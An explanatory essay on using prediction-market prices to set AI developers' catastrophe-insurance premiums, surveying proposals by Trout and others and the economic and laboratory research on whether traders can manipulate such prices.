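# Manipulation of prediction markets when AI premiums or regulation depend on their prices

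## How could a market price set what an AI developer pays?

A prediction market is an exchange where people trade contracts whose value depends on a future event, such as an election result or a hurricane's landfall. The economists Hahn and Tetlock, who edited an early book on the subject, call these "information markets". Companies and governments are interested in them because a contract's price serves as a running forecast by people with money at stake. According to Insurance Journal's *Predicting the Insurability of Prediction Markets* (2026), the exchanges Polymarket and Kalshi together handled over $18 billion of trades in February 2026, up from less than $2 billion a month half a year earlier.

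These forecasts could be used to price the risk of an AI catastrophe. An AI system might one day cause damage that no private insurer could pay for, and the government would then probably have to pay. A government that accepted this in advance could charge AI developers for the protection, with higher charges when the risk is higher. It would need an estimate of the risk, which could come from a market price. But developers can trade too, and a developer that is charged less when the price falls has a reason to push the price down. If it succeeds, the government undercharges for a risk that hasn't changed.

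### Event contracts and their prices

The basic instrument is an event contract, which pays $1 if a stated event happens and nothing otherwise. A catastrophe contract is an event contract on a defined AI disaster, such as "an AI system causes at least $10 billion of damage by the end of next year". Suppose it trades at 2 cents. Someone who thinks the chance is 3% expects to get back 3 cents on average and so expects to profit by buying, while someone who thinks it is 1% expects to profit by selling. Buying raises the price and selling lowers it until the money on the two sides balances. This is the argument for reading a price of 2 cents as a 2% probability, called the contract's implied probability.

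Traders can meet in two ways. The first is an order book, a list of standing offers. Suppose buyers have offered 1.9 cents each for 100,000 contracts, 1.5 cents each for another 200,000, and 1 cent for more. A trader who sells 300,000 contracts uses up the two higher offers, leaving 1 cent as the best offer. She receives $4,900 but would owe $300,000 if the catastrophe happened, so the exchange makes her lock up the difference, $295,100, as collateral. The market's depth is the money it takes to move the price by a given amount.

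An order book needs people on both sides, and for an obscure or unlikely event there may be almost nobody. An automated market maker solves this. It is a program that always quotes a price and moves it by formula as people trade. The best-known formula, the logarithmic market scoring rule, sets the price of a "yes" contract at

p = e^(y/b) / (e^(y/b) + e^(n/b))

where y and n are the numbers of "yes" and "no" contracts that the program has sold so far, and b is a dollar amount that the operator chooses. A larger b makes the price harder to move. Under this rule a trader who buys "no" contracts to bring the price down from p₀ to p₁ pays b × ln(p₀/p₁). With b at $1 million, halving the price from 2 cents to 1 cent costs about $693,000. The trader has not thrown that money away: she now holds some 703,000 "no" contracts, each worth $1 if no catastrophe occurs. The operator, for its part, accepts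 that it may lose money to people who forecast well. Starting from 2 cents, its loss cannot exceed about $3.9 million, and this possible loss is a subsidy that attracts traders.

A market price can misstate a probability even when no one manipulates it. A source quoted in Insurance Journal points out that hedgers will pay more than they think a contract is worth because they want to be rid of a risk. The gap can be large in catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose their money if a defined disaster happens and collect a high yield if it does not. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026), a proposal for such bonds on AI disasters, assumes an expected loss of 2% a year and estimates that a developer would have to pay investors 10% to 14%. Reading that yield as a probability would overstate the danger by a factor of five to seven.

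A price can also stay too high because selling ties up money. A seller who puts up 98 cents for a year to earn 2 cents makes about 2%, so if a safe bond pays more, she may stay out even when she thinks the price is too high. Prices can also be too low. A contract on human extinction would never pay anyone, so nobody has a selfish reason to buy it at any price, however likely extinction is.

### From a price to a premium

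Governments have covered extreme risks before, and Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) describe two American examples in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, private insurers pay roughly the first $500 million of damage from a nuclear accident, the nuclear industry as a whole pays about the next $13 billion, and the government backs both layers. The federal terrorism insurance programme that followed the attacks of September 11, 2001 is, by contrast, a straight subsidy in their view, and they cite evidence that it made policyholders less careful, a problem economists call moral hazard. They also argue that a government cannot credibly promise to stay out, because everyone knows beforehand that it will pay for relief or bail out important firms after a large enough disaster.

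Indemnification turns that unspoken guarantee into a contract in which the government agrees to pay for specified losses and the developer pays a fee. To encourage caution, the fee has to rise with the risk. A firm that could not cover a $10 billion disaster from its own assets has little financial reason to worry about the part it cannot pay. A risk-based fee gives it a reason before anything goes wrong.

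The simplest way to connect such a fee to a market is a price-linked premium, which a formula computes from the implied probability:

premium = implied probability × sum covered

If the catastrophe contract trades at 2 cents, a developer with $10 billion of cover pays a premium of 2%, or $200 million a year. Each one-cent change in the price changes the premium by $100 million a year, whatever caused the change. The formula assumes that a catastrophe would use up the whole cover, so the contract's definition of a catastrophe has to match the policy's. If the contract paid out at $1 billion of damage, its price would include the chance of smaller losses, and the premium for $10 billion of cover would be too high.

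The 2% rate is only an illustration, and private cover would probably cost more. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) reports, from conversations with insurers, that they might sell the leading developers a few hundred million dollars of mandatory catastrophe cover at about 6% to 10% of the limit. Trout expects they would not sell cover much above $500 million.

### Trout's survey

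Cristian Trout, a research fellow at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which insures AI agents, has developed the most detailed plan for charging developers by risk, though it does not use a market. His AI Disaster Insurance Program would require developers to pay a fee for each training run (the computation that produces a new model), based on how dangerous the run looked. Part of the money would go to safety research. Developers would contribute to the projects they found useful, and the state would add public funds according to the pattern of those contributions.

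The estimate of danger would come from a survey of experts, including the developers' own staff, whom Trout wants to include because they know the most. Honest answers are hard to get because the event may not happen for decades, if ever, so nobody can check the answers against the facts. To address this, Trout would use the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring rule that Dražen Prelec of MIT published in 2004.

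The rule asks each respondent two things: her own answer, and her forecast of how everyone else will answer. It then pays her for two things. She earns more the closer her forecast comes to the actual spread of answers. She also earns more if her own answer proves "surprisingly common", meaning that more people gave it than the respondents had collectively predicted. The score for giving answer k is

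ln(share of respondents who gave k / average predicted share for k)

with the average taken as a geometric mean. Suppose the question is whether a training run carries more than a 1% chance of catastrophe. Thirty percent of the experts answer yes, but the predictions cluster around 20%. Everyone who answered yes scores ln(0.30/0.20), or about 0.41. Those who answered no score ln(0.70/0.80), about −0.13, because fewer people gave that answer than the group expected.

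The argument that this rule rewards honesty assumes that a reasonable person treats her own opinion as evidence of what others think. If I have looked at a training run and found it alarming, that is some reason to think others who looked were alarmed too, so I will expect alarm to be more common than people who were not alarmed expect it to be. I will therefore think that the group as a whole underestimates how many share my view, and that my true answer is the one most likely to prove surprisingly common. Prelec proved that honest answers form an equilibrium, meaning that if everyone else is honest, each respondent gets the highest expected score by being honest too. The proof assumes many respondents who start from the same background beliefs and differ only in what they have since learned. The rule's great attraction here is that the payments can be worked out without waiting for a catastrophe.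 Trout argues that the method would draw on private information better than the alternatives, and that a developer could learn from the answers which hazards to fix if it wants a lower fee.

The proof also assumes that respondents care only about their score, but a developer paying the fee also wants the fee to be low. On $10 billion of cover, lowering the estimate by a tenth of a percentage point saves the developer $10 million, far more than any survey is likely to pay for a good answer. If several developers underreport together, the proof's other condition, that everyone else is honest, fails as well. Trout himself expects developers to underreport.

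### A market in the survey's place

A market would replace the survey question with a catastrophe contract. Anyone with money could trade it, including safety researchers and hedge funds that officials had not thought to invite to the survey. Their influence would depend on how much they were willing to stake, and they would profit from being right about the event itself instead of from predicting one another's answers. The price would also change within minutes of bad news. Trout's fee per training run would be awkward to reproduce with a market, however, because each run would need its own contract, with refunds if the developer called the run off. Trading would already be thin with one contract, and it would have to be spread over many.

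Some evidence suggests that prices set by people with money at stake can be more accurate than an official estimate of the risk of a rare disaster. Trout describes a 1981 study that used American nuclear insurers' premiums to infer a rate of about one case of serious core damage in 400 reactor-years. The leading government study at the time had put the rate at one in 20,000. A 1992 review of actual incidents found the insurers' figure closer to the truth. The case is encouraging, but it was an easy test because the insurers inspected the reactors themselves and the power companies could not change the insurers' estimate by trading against it.

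Trout ends his 2025 article by suggesting that prediction markets might help a government set risk-based premiums, but adds that they need considerable work before they are viable. On his project page at MATS, a research training programme, he proposes adapting prediction markets or peer prediction (the family of methods that includes the Bayesian Truth Serum) to forecast AI disasters costing more than about $10 billion. He regards such forecasting as the critical problem in designing a good federal backstop.

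The forum post *Secondary Risk Markets* comes closest to working out how a premium could be linked to a market price, though its author calls the idea half-baked. In its example, Alice wants to borrow a camera worth $1,000. Bob thinks there is a 5% chance she will break it and would insure her for $51. Carol thinks the chance is 9%, but Alice takes the cheaper quote, and Carol has no way to profit if Bob has underestimated the risk. Under the proposal, Bob would have to put up $2,000, half to cover the camera and half to offer for sale as side bets on the same accident, at prices from 0% to 100%. Carol would buy the bets she thought were underpriced, the price would settle near 7%, and Alice's premium could rise with it to $70.

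In a scaled-up version of the scheme, the regulator would estimate the damage from a dangerous activity and trading would set the rate. The discussion below the post includes applying this to AI, in the hope that a risk market could help decide whether a developer should train a given system at all. The price would then trigger regulation as well as set the premium. But because of the extinction problem, the fallback proposed there is ordinary liability and insurance, with bets on nearer-term questions such as how a particular lawsuit will end.

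Other proposals use markets without having a prediction market set what the developer pays. In the scheme that AI Frontiers published, investors would buy catastrophe bonds, but an index of audited safety practices would determine the part of the developer's payment that varies with its conduct. Trout and colleagues doubt that bond prices could reveal much on their own, because the bonds are complicated, developers know far more than investors, and someone still has to do a costly risk assessment before the bonds can be sold.

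At the end of 2026, no government sells AI developers catastrophe cover at a rate set by a prediction market, and no AI regulation takes effect or lapses when a market reaches a given price. Even a backstop with no link to market prices is still only an idea. Trout and colleagues present their layers of AI cover as hypothetical, and *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), by the Washington think tank CSIS, recommends only that Congress prepare a backstop on the Price-Anderson model and phase it in.

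### Three kinds of manipulation

People use "manipulation" for several different things, and a remedy for one may do nothing about another.

Price manipulation means moving the price by trading, without changing the event or how anyone judges it. For example, a developer could sell catastrophe contracts until the price falls from 2 cents to 1 cent. If the low price lasts, the developer's premium on $10 billion of cover would drop by $100 million a year, even though the chance of a catastrophe hasn't changed.

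Settlement manipulation targets the data or the ruling that decides whether a contract pays. After an AI-assisted cyberattack, for example, it might be unclear whether the damage passed $10 billion or whether the AI caused it, and a party with money at stake could pressure whoever decides. CSIS cites a similar dispute between the drug company Merck and its insurers over the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack, in which about $1.4 billion depended on whether an exclusion for acts of war applied. It says any law on AI catastrophes should define the event, the loss threshold and the certifying authority in advance. In a prediction market, a weak procedure would distort prices long before any disaster. Traders are paid according to the ruling, so they forecast the ruling, and if they expect a lenient judge, the price will be too low from the start.

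The third kind, outcome manipulation, changes the event itself. An engineer who has bet that a product will ship late can delay it. Marco Ottaviani and Peter Norman Sørensen modeled this problem for prediction markets inside companies, where the people who know most about an outcome often control it, and worked out how much manipulation to expect and how it affects prices. One reader of *Secondary Risk Markets* noticed the same flaw in the camera example, where Carol has a reason to break the camera once she holds bets that pay if it breaks. With catastrophe contracts, holders of "yes" have a reason to cause the catastrophe because they profit from it. A developer that has pushed the price down by selling loses money if disaster strikes, so its position, taken alone, gives it a further reason to prevent one.

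### The Policy Analysis Market

These fears have already helped to end one government market. In 2001 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began funding work on prediction markets, and one of the projects became the Policy Analysis Market. Robin Hanson, a George Mason University economist who worked on it and devised the logarithmic rule above, describes it in *The Policy Analysis Market (and FutureMAP) Archive*. Traders would have forecast military activity, political instability and economic growth in eight Middle Eastern countries, along with combinations of events, such as how withdrawing American troops from Saudi Arabia would affect stability there. An automated market maker with a $50,000 subsidy would have quoted the prices. The designers limited individual bets to a few tens of dollars.

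On July 28, 2003, days before the first testers were due to register, Senators Ron Wyden and Byron Dorgan held a press conference opposing the Policy Analysis Market. Its website had shown sample contracts on the assassination of Yasser Arafat and a North Korean missile attack. Hanson says that the designers never planned to take bets on individual terrorist attacks and that the samples were colourful filler in the background of a screen. The secretary of defense cancelled the programme the next morning. Hanson says that nobody in Congress asked the team whether the accusations were true before the cancellation.

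Worries about manipulation only partly explain why the market was cancelled, though later writers often give them as the reason. According to Roll Call's *Dorgan, Wyden Decry DOD's Terrorism Futures Market* (2003), the senators warned that terrorists might trade to profit from their own attacks, which is outcome manipulation, or "bet against them in order to mislead U.S. intelligence authorities", which is price manipulation. But when Dorgan attacked the plan on the Senate floor the same day, in *DARPA and the Futures Market* (2003), he called it offensive, useless and a waste of money, and did not mention manipulation. Wyden likewise spoke of waste and doubtful morality in *Wyden Wins in Fight Against Government Waste* (2003), the press release that followed the cancellation. The economist Joseph Stiglitz did object that the market could be manipulated, but he published his criticism on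 July 31, two days after the Pentagon had dropped the plan.

Hanson's team took the objection seriously from the beginning and started laboratory experiments on price manipulation well before any senator complained. The market never opened, so nobody learned whether a hostile trader could have manipulated its prices.

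## Why might other traders cancel a manipulator's trades?

Hanson responds to the fear of manipulation by first noting that manipulators lose money. Suppose the real chance of an AI catastrophe is 2%, and a developer sells contracts that pay $1 if one happens until the price falls to 1 cent. A trader who thinks the price is too low can then buy a million contracts for $10,000 and expect to get back $20,000, at the developer's expense. Her buying also raises the price, and if traders like her keep buying for as long as they expect a profit, the price returns to 2 cents.

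Hanson goes further and claims that manipulators make prices more accurate. He made this case in a blog post, *Rah Price Manipulators*, in reply to the journalist Matthew Yglesias, who had argued that polluters might gladly lose money in a prediction market on climate change if the resulting price weakened support for clean-energy laws. The worry about AI developers is much the same. Hanson replied that manipulators are in effect "noise traders", the economists' name for people whose trades have nothing to do with what a contract is worth. Research costs money, and there is little to gain from it when nobody trades foolishly. Noise traders increase the reward for research, so more informed traders enter the market and prices generally become more accurate.

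### A market with a manipulator in it

Hanson and Oprea (2009), in *A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy*, expressed this argument mathematically by adapting the economist Albert Kyle's 1985 model, a standard account of how private information gets into prices. In the model, informed traders know something about what the contract is worth, while noise traders buy and sell at random. A market maker takes the other side of all their orders. He sees only the net total and can't tell who sent what, so he sets the price at the contract's expected value given that total. Heavy buying may mean that informed traders know of some danger, so he raises the price.

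Hanson and Oprea added a manipulator to this model. She cares about both her trading profit and how close the price comes to a target. Her dislike of missing the target is quadratic, so a miss of 2 cents bothers her four times as much as a miss of 1 cent. The other traders don't know her target, but they know its average and how widely it varies.

A version with one round of trading and a single informed trader is enough to show what happens. The market maker sets the price by the rule

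p = p₀ + λ(X − E[X])

where p₀ is the price before trading, X is the net number of contracts that people buy, E[X] is the number he expected, and λ is how far he moves the price for each unexpected contract. The manipulator maximizes her trading profit minus k(p − t)², where t is her target and k is how much she cares about it. Her best trade works out as

z = 2k(t̄ − p₀) + k(t − t̄)/(1 + kλ)

where t̄ is the average target. The first term contains only things that everyone knows, so the market maker expects that part of her trade and subtracts it. Only the second term affects the price, and on average it is zero. This is why the expected target has no effect.

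For example, suppose everyone expects a developer to sell 300,000 catastrophe contracts. If the market maker sees net sales of 300,000, he learns nothing and leaves the price at 2 cents. If the developer doesn't sell, the market maker sees 300,000 fewer net sales than he expected, attributes the difference to informed buying, and raises the price. So the developer has to sell 300,000 contracts just to keep the price at 2 cents.

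The second term draws in informed traders. Suppose that research typically shows the true chance to be one percentage point above or below 2%, and that uninformed orders typically swing by 100,000 contracts either way. In Kyle's model, a trader who does the research expects to earn $500 before paying for it. If a manipulator with a hard-to-guess target raises the typical swing to 400,000 contracts, she can hide a trade four times as large among the other orders and expects to earn $2,000. If the research costs $1,500, it is worth doing only when the manipulator is present. Her trades then move the price, on average, halfway from 2 cents to the true chance, whereas without the research it would stay at 2 cents. The manipulator's extra noise does not make the price less accurate, because the informed trader increases her own orders to match.

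A particular manipulator can still succeed. In *Rah Price Manipulators*, Hanson grants that a trade can move the price if others think the trader may know something and don't know how eager she is to manipulate. His claim is about the average over all the desires a manipulator might have had. In the model, the market maker can't tell a manipulator from an insider with true information, so it moves the price equally far for both. But the insider's trades push the price towards the truth, while the unexpected part of the manipulator's trades is as likely to push it up as down. A government that charged a price-linked premium for many years would therefore collect about the right amount in total, but a developer that was unusually keen on a low price in a given year would still pay too little for cover.

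### What the result depends on

Huang and Shoham (2014), in *Price Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, note that Hanson and Oprea assume everyone knows the average and variance of the manipulator's target. Huang and Shoham find it unsurprising that traders with this knowledge can cancel the average. They add that the result is about average accuracy and does not apply to markets that use a scoring rule, such as the logarithmic one.

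Other traders also need enough money to cancel a manipulator's trades. Kyle-style models assume that traders care only about expected profit and never run short of collateral. Deck, Lin and Porter (2010) report in *Affecting policy by manipulating prediction markets* that determined, well-funded manipulators could make prices in laboratory markets uninformative.

Traders also have to be able to buy information at a price their trading profits can cover. In a model by the economist Christoph Siemroth, traders start with an opinion and decide how much effort to put into learning more. Those with the most money, or with opinions close to the current price, have the strongest incentive to investigate. Presumably someone already sure of the answer doesn't expect research to change her bet. So when a price is manipulated, the traders who do research are mainly those who find the price roughly believable,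 and others trade against it based on the opinions they already have.

Treating manipulators as noise traders, whose orders are unrelated to the danger, is also a problem when the manipulator is an AI developer, because a developer knows things about its own systems that outsiders don't. If its tests go badly, it may expect the news to leak and the price to rise, and so sell more to hold the price down. Its sales would then be largest when the danger was greatest.

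### Cautious traders who learn from the price

*How manipulable are prediction markets?* (Rasooly and Rozzi, 2025) models traders who are more ordinary. Each has a fixed amount of money and her own belief about the event, and each is risk-averse, so she limits her stake unless she is certain. They trade with an automated market maker, which doesn't reason about anyone's motives. It holds a stock of "yes" contracts and a stock of "no" contracts, and it keeps the product of the two quantities constant. The price of "yes" equals the share of "no" contracts in the total stock, so it rises as people take "yes" contracts out.

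Now an outsider buys "yes" contracts, which raises their price. Traders who still think "yes" is underpriced hold less of it at the higher price. Traders who already thought it overpriced buy more "no" contracts, and those whose beliefs lie between the old price and the new one switch from "yes" to "no". All of these trades push the price back down.

Other traders reverse only part of the manipulator's price change. Rasooly and Rozzi simulated a market of 11 traders with 100 units of money each and beliefs spread evenly from 0% to 100%. The price settled at 50%, and then an outsider bought enough to raise it to 55%. With the stocks they assumed, this cost about 106 units, or a tenth of what the traders owned in total. One trader at a time, picked at random, then adjusted her holdings. On average over 10,000 runs, the traders undid around 40% of the increase, which left the price near 53%.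 Since the outsider never sells what she bought, the other traders must hold the opposite bet for as long as the market lasts, and a risk-averse trader holds a larger bet only if the price stays somewhat in her favour. Reversion also slows because each step back towards the old price leaves less profit in the next one.

Prices reverted faster and more completely when Rasooly and Rozzi raised the number of traders to as many as 61, and when the traders' initial beliefs were closer together. Reversion was weaker when traders learned from the price, although doing so is sensible in a market without manipulators. A trader who thinks the chance of a catastrophe is 4%, and who gives the market price as much weight as her own opinion, will lower her estimate to 2.5% after someone pushes the price to 1 cent. She will still buy, but less than she would have at 4%. When traders gave the price full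 weight, it did not revert at all. People disagree widely about the risk of AI catastrophe, and few of them have information of their own, so a catastrophe contract would probably be close to the settings in which the model's prices revert least.

A bigger market may give less protection against manipulation than its size suggests. Rasooly and Rozzi expect a price change of a given size to last longer in a high-value market. Such a change costs more to produce there, but it also costs more to undo, and traders may take a very expensive trade as a sign that whoever made it knows something. Rasooly and Rozzi suspect this effect has a limit, because a very large price change stops looking credible. Their field experiment used only modest shocks of five percentage points, and prices reverted only partly.

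### How much of the market's money the manipulator controls

Smart, Mark and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, give a formula for the size of the distortion. They simulated an election market in which 100 traders differ in expertise, wealth, caution and willingness to change their minds. To these they added a "whale", a trader with a large share of all the money in the market and a fixed, wrong opinion about the outcome. Suppose the whale has a share ρ of the money and trades as if the probability were W, while everyone else is right on average that it is η. Each side's demand is proportional to its money and to the gap between its opinion and the price m. The price settles when the two demands cancel:

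(1 − ρ)(η − m) + ρ(W − m) = 0

This gives m − η = ρ(W − η), so the error in the price equals the whale's share of the money times the whale's error.

The formula suggests that a developer would find it fairly hard to greatly distort the price of a catastrophe contract worth 2 cents. The developer can't act as if the chance were below zero, so it would need half of all the money in the market to bring the price down to 1 cent. A small distortion would be much easier, since the developer could lower the price by 0.2 cents with a tenth of the money. On $10 billion of cover, that would reduce its premium by $20 million a year.

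In the simulations, a whale whose opinion was ten percentage points too high needed about 40% of the money to cause meaningful error. The formula has no safety threshold, and the simulated price was noisy enough to hide smaller distortions, so a whale with less than 40% could still distort the price.

The formula also depends heavily on how cautious the other traders are. Under the betting rule behind it, a trader who thinks the chance is 2% and sees a price of 1 cent stakes only about 1% of her money, because she expects to lose the stake 98 times out of 100. A developer acting as if the chance were zero stakes everything. If each side has $100 million, the honest traders buy about $1 million of contracts, and the developer locks up its whole $100 million as collateral to sell them those contracts. Honest traders who cared only about expected profit would stake far more and push the price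 back towards 2 cents.

Smart and colleagues then let the other traders copy the price, as Rasooly and Rozzi did. With a whale holding 30% of the money, weak or moderate copying barely changed how quickly the price recovered. When traders relied entirely on the price, it recovered more slowly and swung up and down on the way. Stubborn traders, who were slow to take in new information, also made the error last longer.

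Well-informed traders in these simulations earned more when a whale was present, as Hanson's argument requires. The simulations leave out the next step, in which those earnings attract new people. The model fixes at the start who is informed and how much money each trader brings, and Rasooly and Rozzi's traders are also a closed group. These results describe how existing traders cope with a manipulator, so they don't refute Hanson and Oprea, who let the prospect of profit bring in more research. They do show how much the optimistic conclusion depends on that extra research. But the simulations are too optimistic in another respect, because their traders get a fresh, unbiased reading of the true chance at every step, and nobody gets such readings of the chance of an AI catastrophe.

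### Traders with a known stake in the price

The whale in these simulations is wrong about the election, but a developer that wants a low premium may know the truth, and other traders can reason about why it is selling. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2014) studied this situation in *Market manipulation with outside incentives*, using a market that runs on the logarithmic rule. In their example, a vaccine maker trades in a market on how bad the flu season will be. The government buys more vaccines when the final price is higher, so the company wants the price high. The company trades first, and a second trader, who has his own information and no stake in vaccines, trades last.

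In one worked case, the company thinks the chance of a bad season is 64% if it has seen worrying signs and 54% if it has not. Outside the market, it earns $1 times the final price. If it has seen no worrying signs and the rule's parameter b is $1, pushing the price up to 64% costs it an expected 2 cents, but it gains 10 cents if the second trader believes the signal. So the company would bluff. The second trader knows this, so a price of 64% does not convince him that the company has seen worrying signs.

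But a company that really has seen worrying signs can convince the second trader by overshooting, pushing the price to about 75%. A bluffer would have to lose the full 10 cents to imitate it, so bluffing no longer pays. The honest company loses only about 3 cents, because it thinks a high price is closer to the truth. The second trader can therefore take 75% as proof of the worrying signs and move the price to the level that their combined information supports. Chen and colleagues compare this to the economist Michael Spence's theory of education, in which able workers get degrees because less able ones would find a degree too hard to be worth getting.

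There are always other equilibria, in which the company makes the same trade whatever it has seen and its information is lost. Overshooting also stops working when the second trader isn't sure whether the first has a stake in the price. Chen and colleagues prove that if the possible stake is large enough, a company that has a stake and has seen no worrying signs will trade like a disinterested trader who has seen some. The final price then can't reflect everything the two traders know.

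An AI developer wants a low price rather than a high one, and it has far more money at stake. Suppose a developer has $10 billion of cover and privately thinks the chance of a catastrophe is 2%, in a market where b is $1 million. Selling until the price is 0.1 cents costs it an expected $41,000 compared with leaving the price at 2 cents. If other traders took the sale as good news and the final price ended up one cent lower, its premium would fall by $100 million. A developer that really had good news would have to push the price so low that bluffing developers would lose money by copying it, and that price would be a decimal with more than two thousand zeros after the point. No exchange quotes such prices, so the developer can't use a costly trade to prove that its news is real.

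Other traders would then do best to ignore the developer's trades. Huang and Shoham reach this result for a manipulator who doesn't care about trading losses. If the other trader knows who she is, he disregards her trade and sets the price by his own information, so she can affect the final price only by trading last. If he has no idea that manipulators exist, she pretends to have the most extreme information possible and he believes her. If he suspects she is a manipulator but isn't sure, she chooses at random which of several strong signals to fake, so that none of them becomes too suspicious.

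When other traders ignore the developer's trades, the developer can't move the price by bluffing, but the government also loses the developer's knowledge. Trout wanted developers' staff in his survey because of what they know.

### Everyone knows the direction, but not the strength

A catastrophe market would fall somewhere between these cases. Every trader would know that developers want a low price, and anyone could use the premium formula to work out how much each developer would gain from a one-cent fall. Traders usually know less than this about a manipulator, so this favours Hanson and Oprea's conclusion. But exchanges don't usually show who is behind an order. A developer could sell through a fund, and its orders would look like those of someone who honestly thinks the danger is exaggerated. The other traders would then be unsure whether the seller has a stake, which is the situation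 Chen and colleagues found damaging.

Traders would also have to guess how hard developers are pushing the price down on average. That depends on how much cash the firms are willing to tie up, how much they fear prosecution, and whether each firm is relying on its rivals to do the selling. A wrong guess would bias the price. In the earlier example with the larger swing in orders, the market maker moves the price by one cent for every 800,000 unexpected contracts. If he expects developers to sell 300,000 contracts and they actually sell 500,000 on average, the price will be a quarter of a cent too low on average, which saves developers $25 million a year on $10 billion of cover. If he expects too much selling, the price will be too high and developers will overpay.

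Traders in election markets can improve their guesses with practice, because elections recur and they can compare earlier prices with the results. Traders in catastrophe contracts get almost no such practice, and even 300 years without a catastrophe would favour a yearly chance of 1% over one of 2% by only about 20 to 1.

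## What happens in laboratory markets when traders are paid to distort the price?

Laboratory markets offer repeated rounds with known answers, which a catastrophe market would lack. The experimenter decides what an asset is worth, what each trader knows about it and who earns a bonus for distorting its price. She can then run the same market without the bonus and compare the results. The traders are usually students playing for about $20 or $30 in rounds that last a few minutes.

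Manipulators did little harm in early experiments, but in a later one a single manipulator could make the price uninformative. Much of the difference is due to how well the market worked before the manipulator arrived and how much she stood to lose by trading.

### A bonus for a high price

Hanson, Oprea and the economist David Porter published an early test in 2006, *Information Aggregation and Manipulation in an Experimental Market*. In eight sessions, 96 students traded an asset that could be worth 0, 40 or 100. If it was worth 40, the experimenters told half the traders that it was not worth 0 and the other half that it was not worth 100. No trader knew the value alone, but the two clues together revealed it. The experiment tested whether trading would bring that information into the price. In the manipulation sessions, half the traders also earned a bonus that rose with the median price.

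The traders with the bonus bid higher. The other traders knew which way the bonus pushed and offset it by accepting lower prices (a median of 55, against 60.9). Prices were no less accurate than in the sessions without a bonus. This fits the model of Hanson and Oprea, in which other traders cancel whatever part of the manipulation they expect.

But prices were inaccurate even in the sessions without manipulators. An asset worth 100 traded only about 20 higher than a worthless one, whereas in a perfect market the difference would have been 100. Because the prices contained so little information, manipulators couldn't make them much less accurate.

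The design itself may be at fault. It came from a 1988 experiment by Charles Plott and Shyam Sunder, which became standard evidence that markets pool scattered knowledge. In *When Do Security Markets Aggregate Dispersed Information?*, Corgnet, Deck and colleagues (2019) point out that Plott and Sunder had only a few observations. When they repeated the experiment on a larger scale, they largely failed to reproduce the main result. They found another combination of market features that did pool information reliably, and concluded that one should expect such pooling only in limited circumstances.

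The bonus also gave each manipulator a reason to leave the work to the others. Suppose raising the price costs one trader $10 in losses, and the higher price pays each of six manipulators $4. The group gains $14 overall, but the trader who raised the price loses $6. Deck and colleagues note this free-rider problem in both this experiment and the one that followed. The manipulators may have failed partly because they didn't try very hard.

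### Observers who act on the price

A government that sets a premium would watch the market from outside. In *Can Manipulators Mislead Prediction Market Observers?*, Oprea, Porter and colleagues (2008) included people in a similar position by adding forecasters who saw the trading but could not take part. Tila and Porter, two members of the same team, describe the set-up most fully in *Group Prediction in Information Markets With and Without Trading Information*.

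Eight traders each began a round with 200 units of cash and two tickets. A ticket would pay either 100 or nothing, with equal chances, and each trader received a private clue that was right two times out of three. Each clue therefore doubles or halves the odds. If six clues point to 100 and two point to 0, the odds of a payout are 2⁶⁻² = 16 to 1, or a 94% chance, so an ideal market would price a ticket at 94. Five forecasters watched every bid, offer and trade, then guessed whether a ticket would pay 100 or 0 and earned 250 if they were right.

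In the manipulation sessions, four of the eight traders had a target, either 100 or 0, and earned an extra 40 for each forecaster who guessed it. These manipulators still bore their own trading losses. The target matched the truth in half the rounds. The manipulators raised the average price by seven points when the target was 100 but had no effect on it when the target was 0. Oprea and colleagues found no evidence that the forecasters became less accurate.

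The manipulators' failure to push prices down may only reflect the rules of the experiment. The supply of tickets was fixed, so a manipulator who wanted a low price would soon have run out of tickets to sell. An AI developer would also want a lower price, but on a real exchange it could keep selling new contracts for as long as it could put up collateral.

Tila and Porter then showed new forecasters much more limited recordings of the same markets, with a chart of completed trades and only the last bid and offer before the close. Some forecast alone and others in groups of three. The table gives the accuracy that Tila and Porter's regression implies for rounds in which six of the eight clues pointed the same way. A forecast counts as accurate if it matches the guess someone would make after seeing all eight clues, and a coin flip would score 50%.

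| What the forecasters saw | No manipulators | Manipulators |
|---|---|---|
| Every bid, offer and trade, alone | 74% | 68% |
| Price history, alone | 69% | 53% |
| Price history, in groups of three | 60% | 51% |

When manipulators were in the market, forecasters who saw only the price history did about as well as chance. Conferring with each other didn't help them, and it made their forecasts worse when there were no manipulators. A price-linked premium would be limited in much the same way, since its formula uses the price and ignores the rest of the order book.

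The top row also casts some doubt on the original finding. It covers the forecasters from the experiment by Oprea and colleagues, and Tila and Porter's regression shows a statistically significant loss of accuracy when manipulators were present. The loss is small and hard to be sure of with three sessions of each kind, but it is more cautious to describe the original result as no evidence of harm than as proof that there was none.

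### A robot that buys early and sells late

Veiga and Vorsatz (2008), in *Aggregation and Dissemination of Information in Experimental Asset Markets*, replaced the human manipulator with a program, or robot, so the manipulation did not depend on a person's effort. In 36 sessions, 432 students traded an asset worth 125, 375 or 525. Each of the 12 students in a session began every round with four shares. In half the sessions, the robot also traded. It bought ten shares early in the round, whatever the price, and later sold those ten along with four of its own. The students knew that an uninformed robot was trading, but not what it would do.

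Veiga and Vorsatz also varied what the students knew. In some sessions, six or all twelve of them could rule out one of the three possible values. In others, four students knew the exact value and the other eight knew nothing. The robot clearly raised the average price only when the asset was worth 125 and four traders knew it. The price then averaged 303, compared with 234 without the robot. Uninformed traders could mistake the robot's early purchases for those of an insider who knew that the value was high. Where insiders had only partial knowledge, heavy buying was weaker evidence of a high value, and prices barely moved.

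The effect had faded by the end of the round. The last trade averaged 237 with the robot and 213 without it, a gap that could easily be chance. The evidence that the robot raised the average price is also fairly weak, because Veiga and Vorsatz compared prices in nine situations and this one only narrowly passed the usual 5% test. Nine independent tests would produce at least one such result by luck more than a third of the time. However, in an earlier experiment of theirs, with fewer shares and fewer insiders, the robot raised even the final price when the asset's value was low.

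The robot made money even though it ignored prices. It earned between 1,391 and 1,502 a round on average, depending on what the students knew, while a trader who did nothing would have earned 1,367. Veiga and Vorsatz conclude that manipulation is profitable, but the robot probably profited because it ended each round without shares. Prices were generally too high, so anyone who sold did well. The robot's buying and reselling seems to have cost it money, since a trader who just sold her four shares at the average price would have earned between about 1,516 and 1,569.

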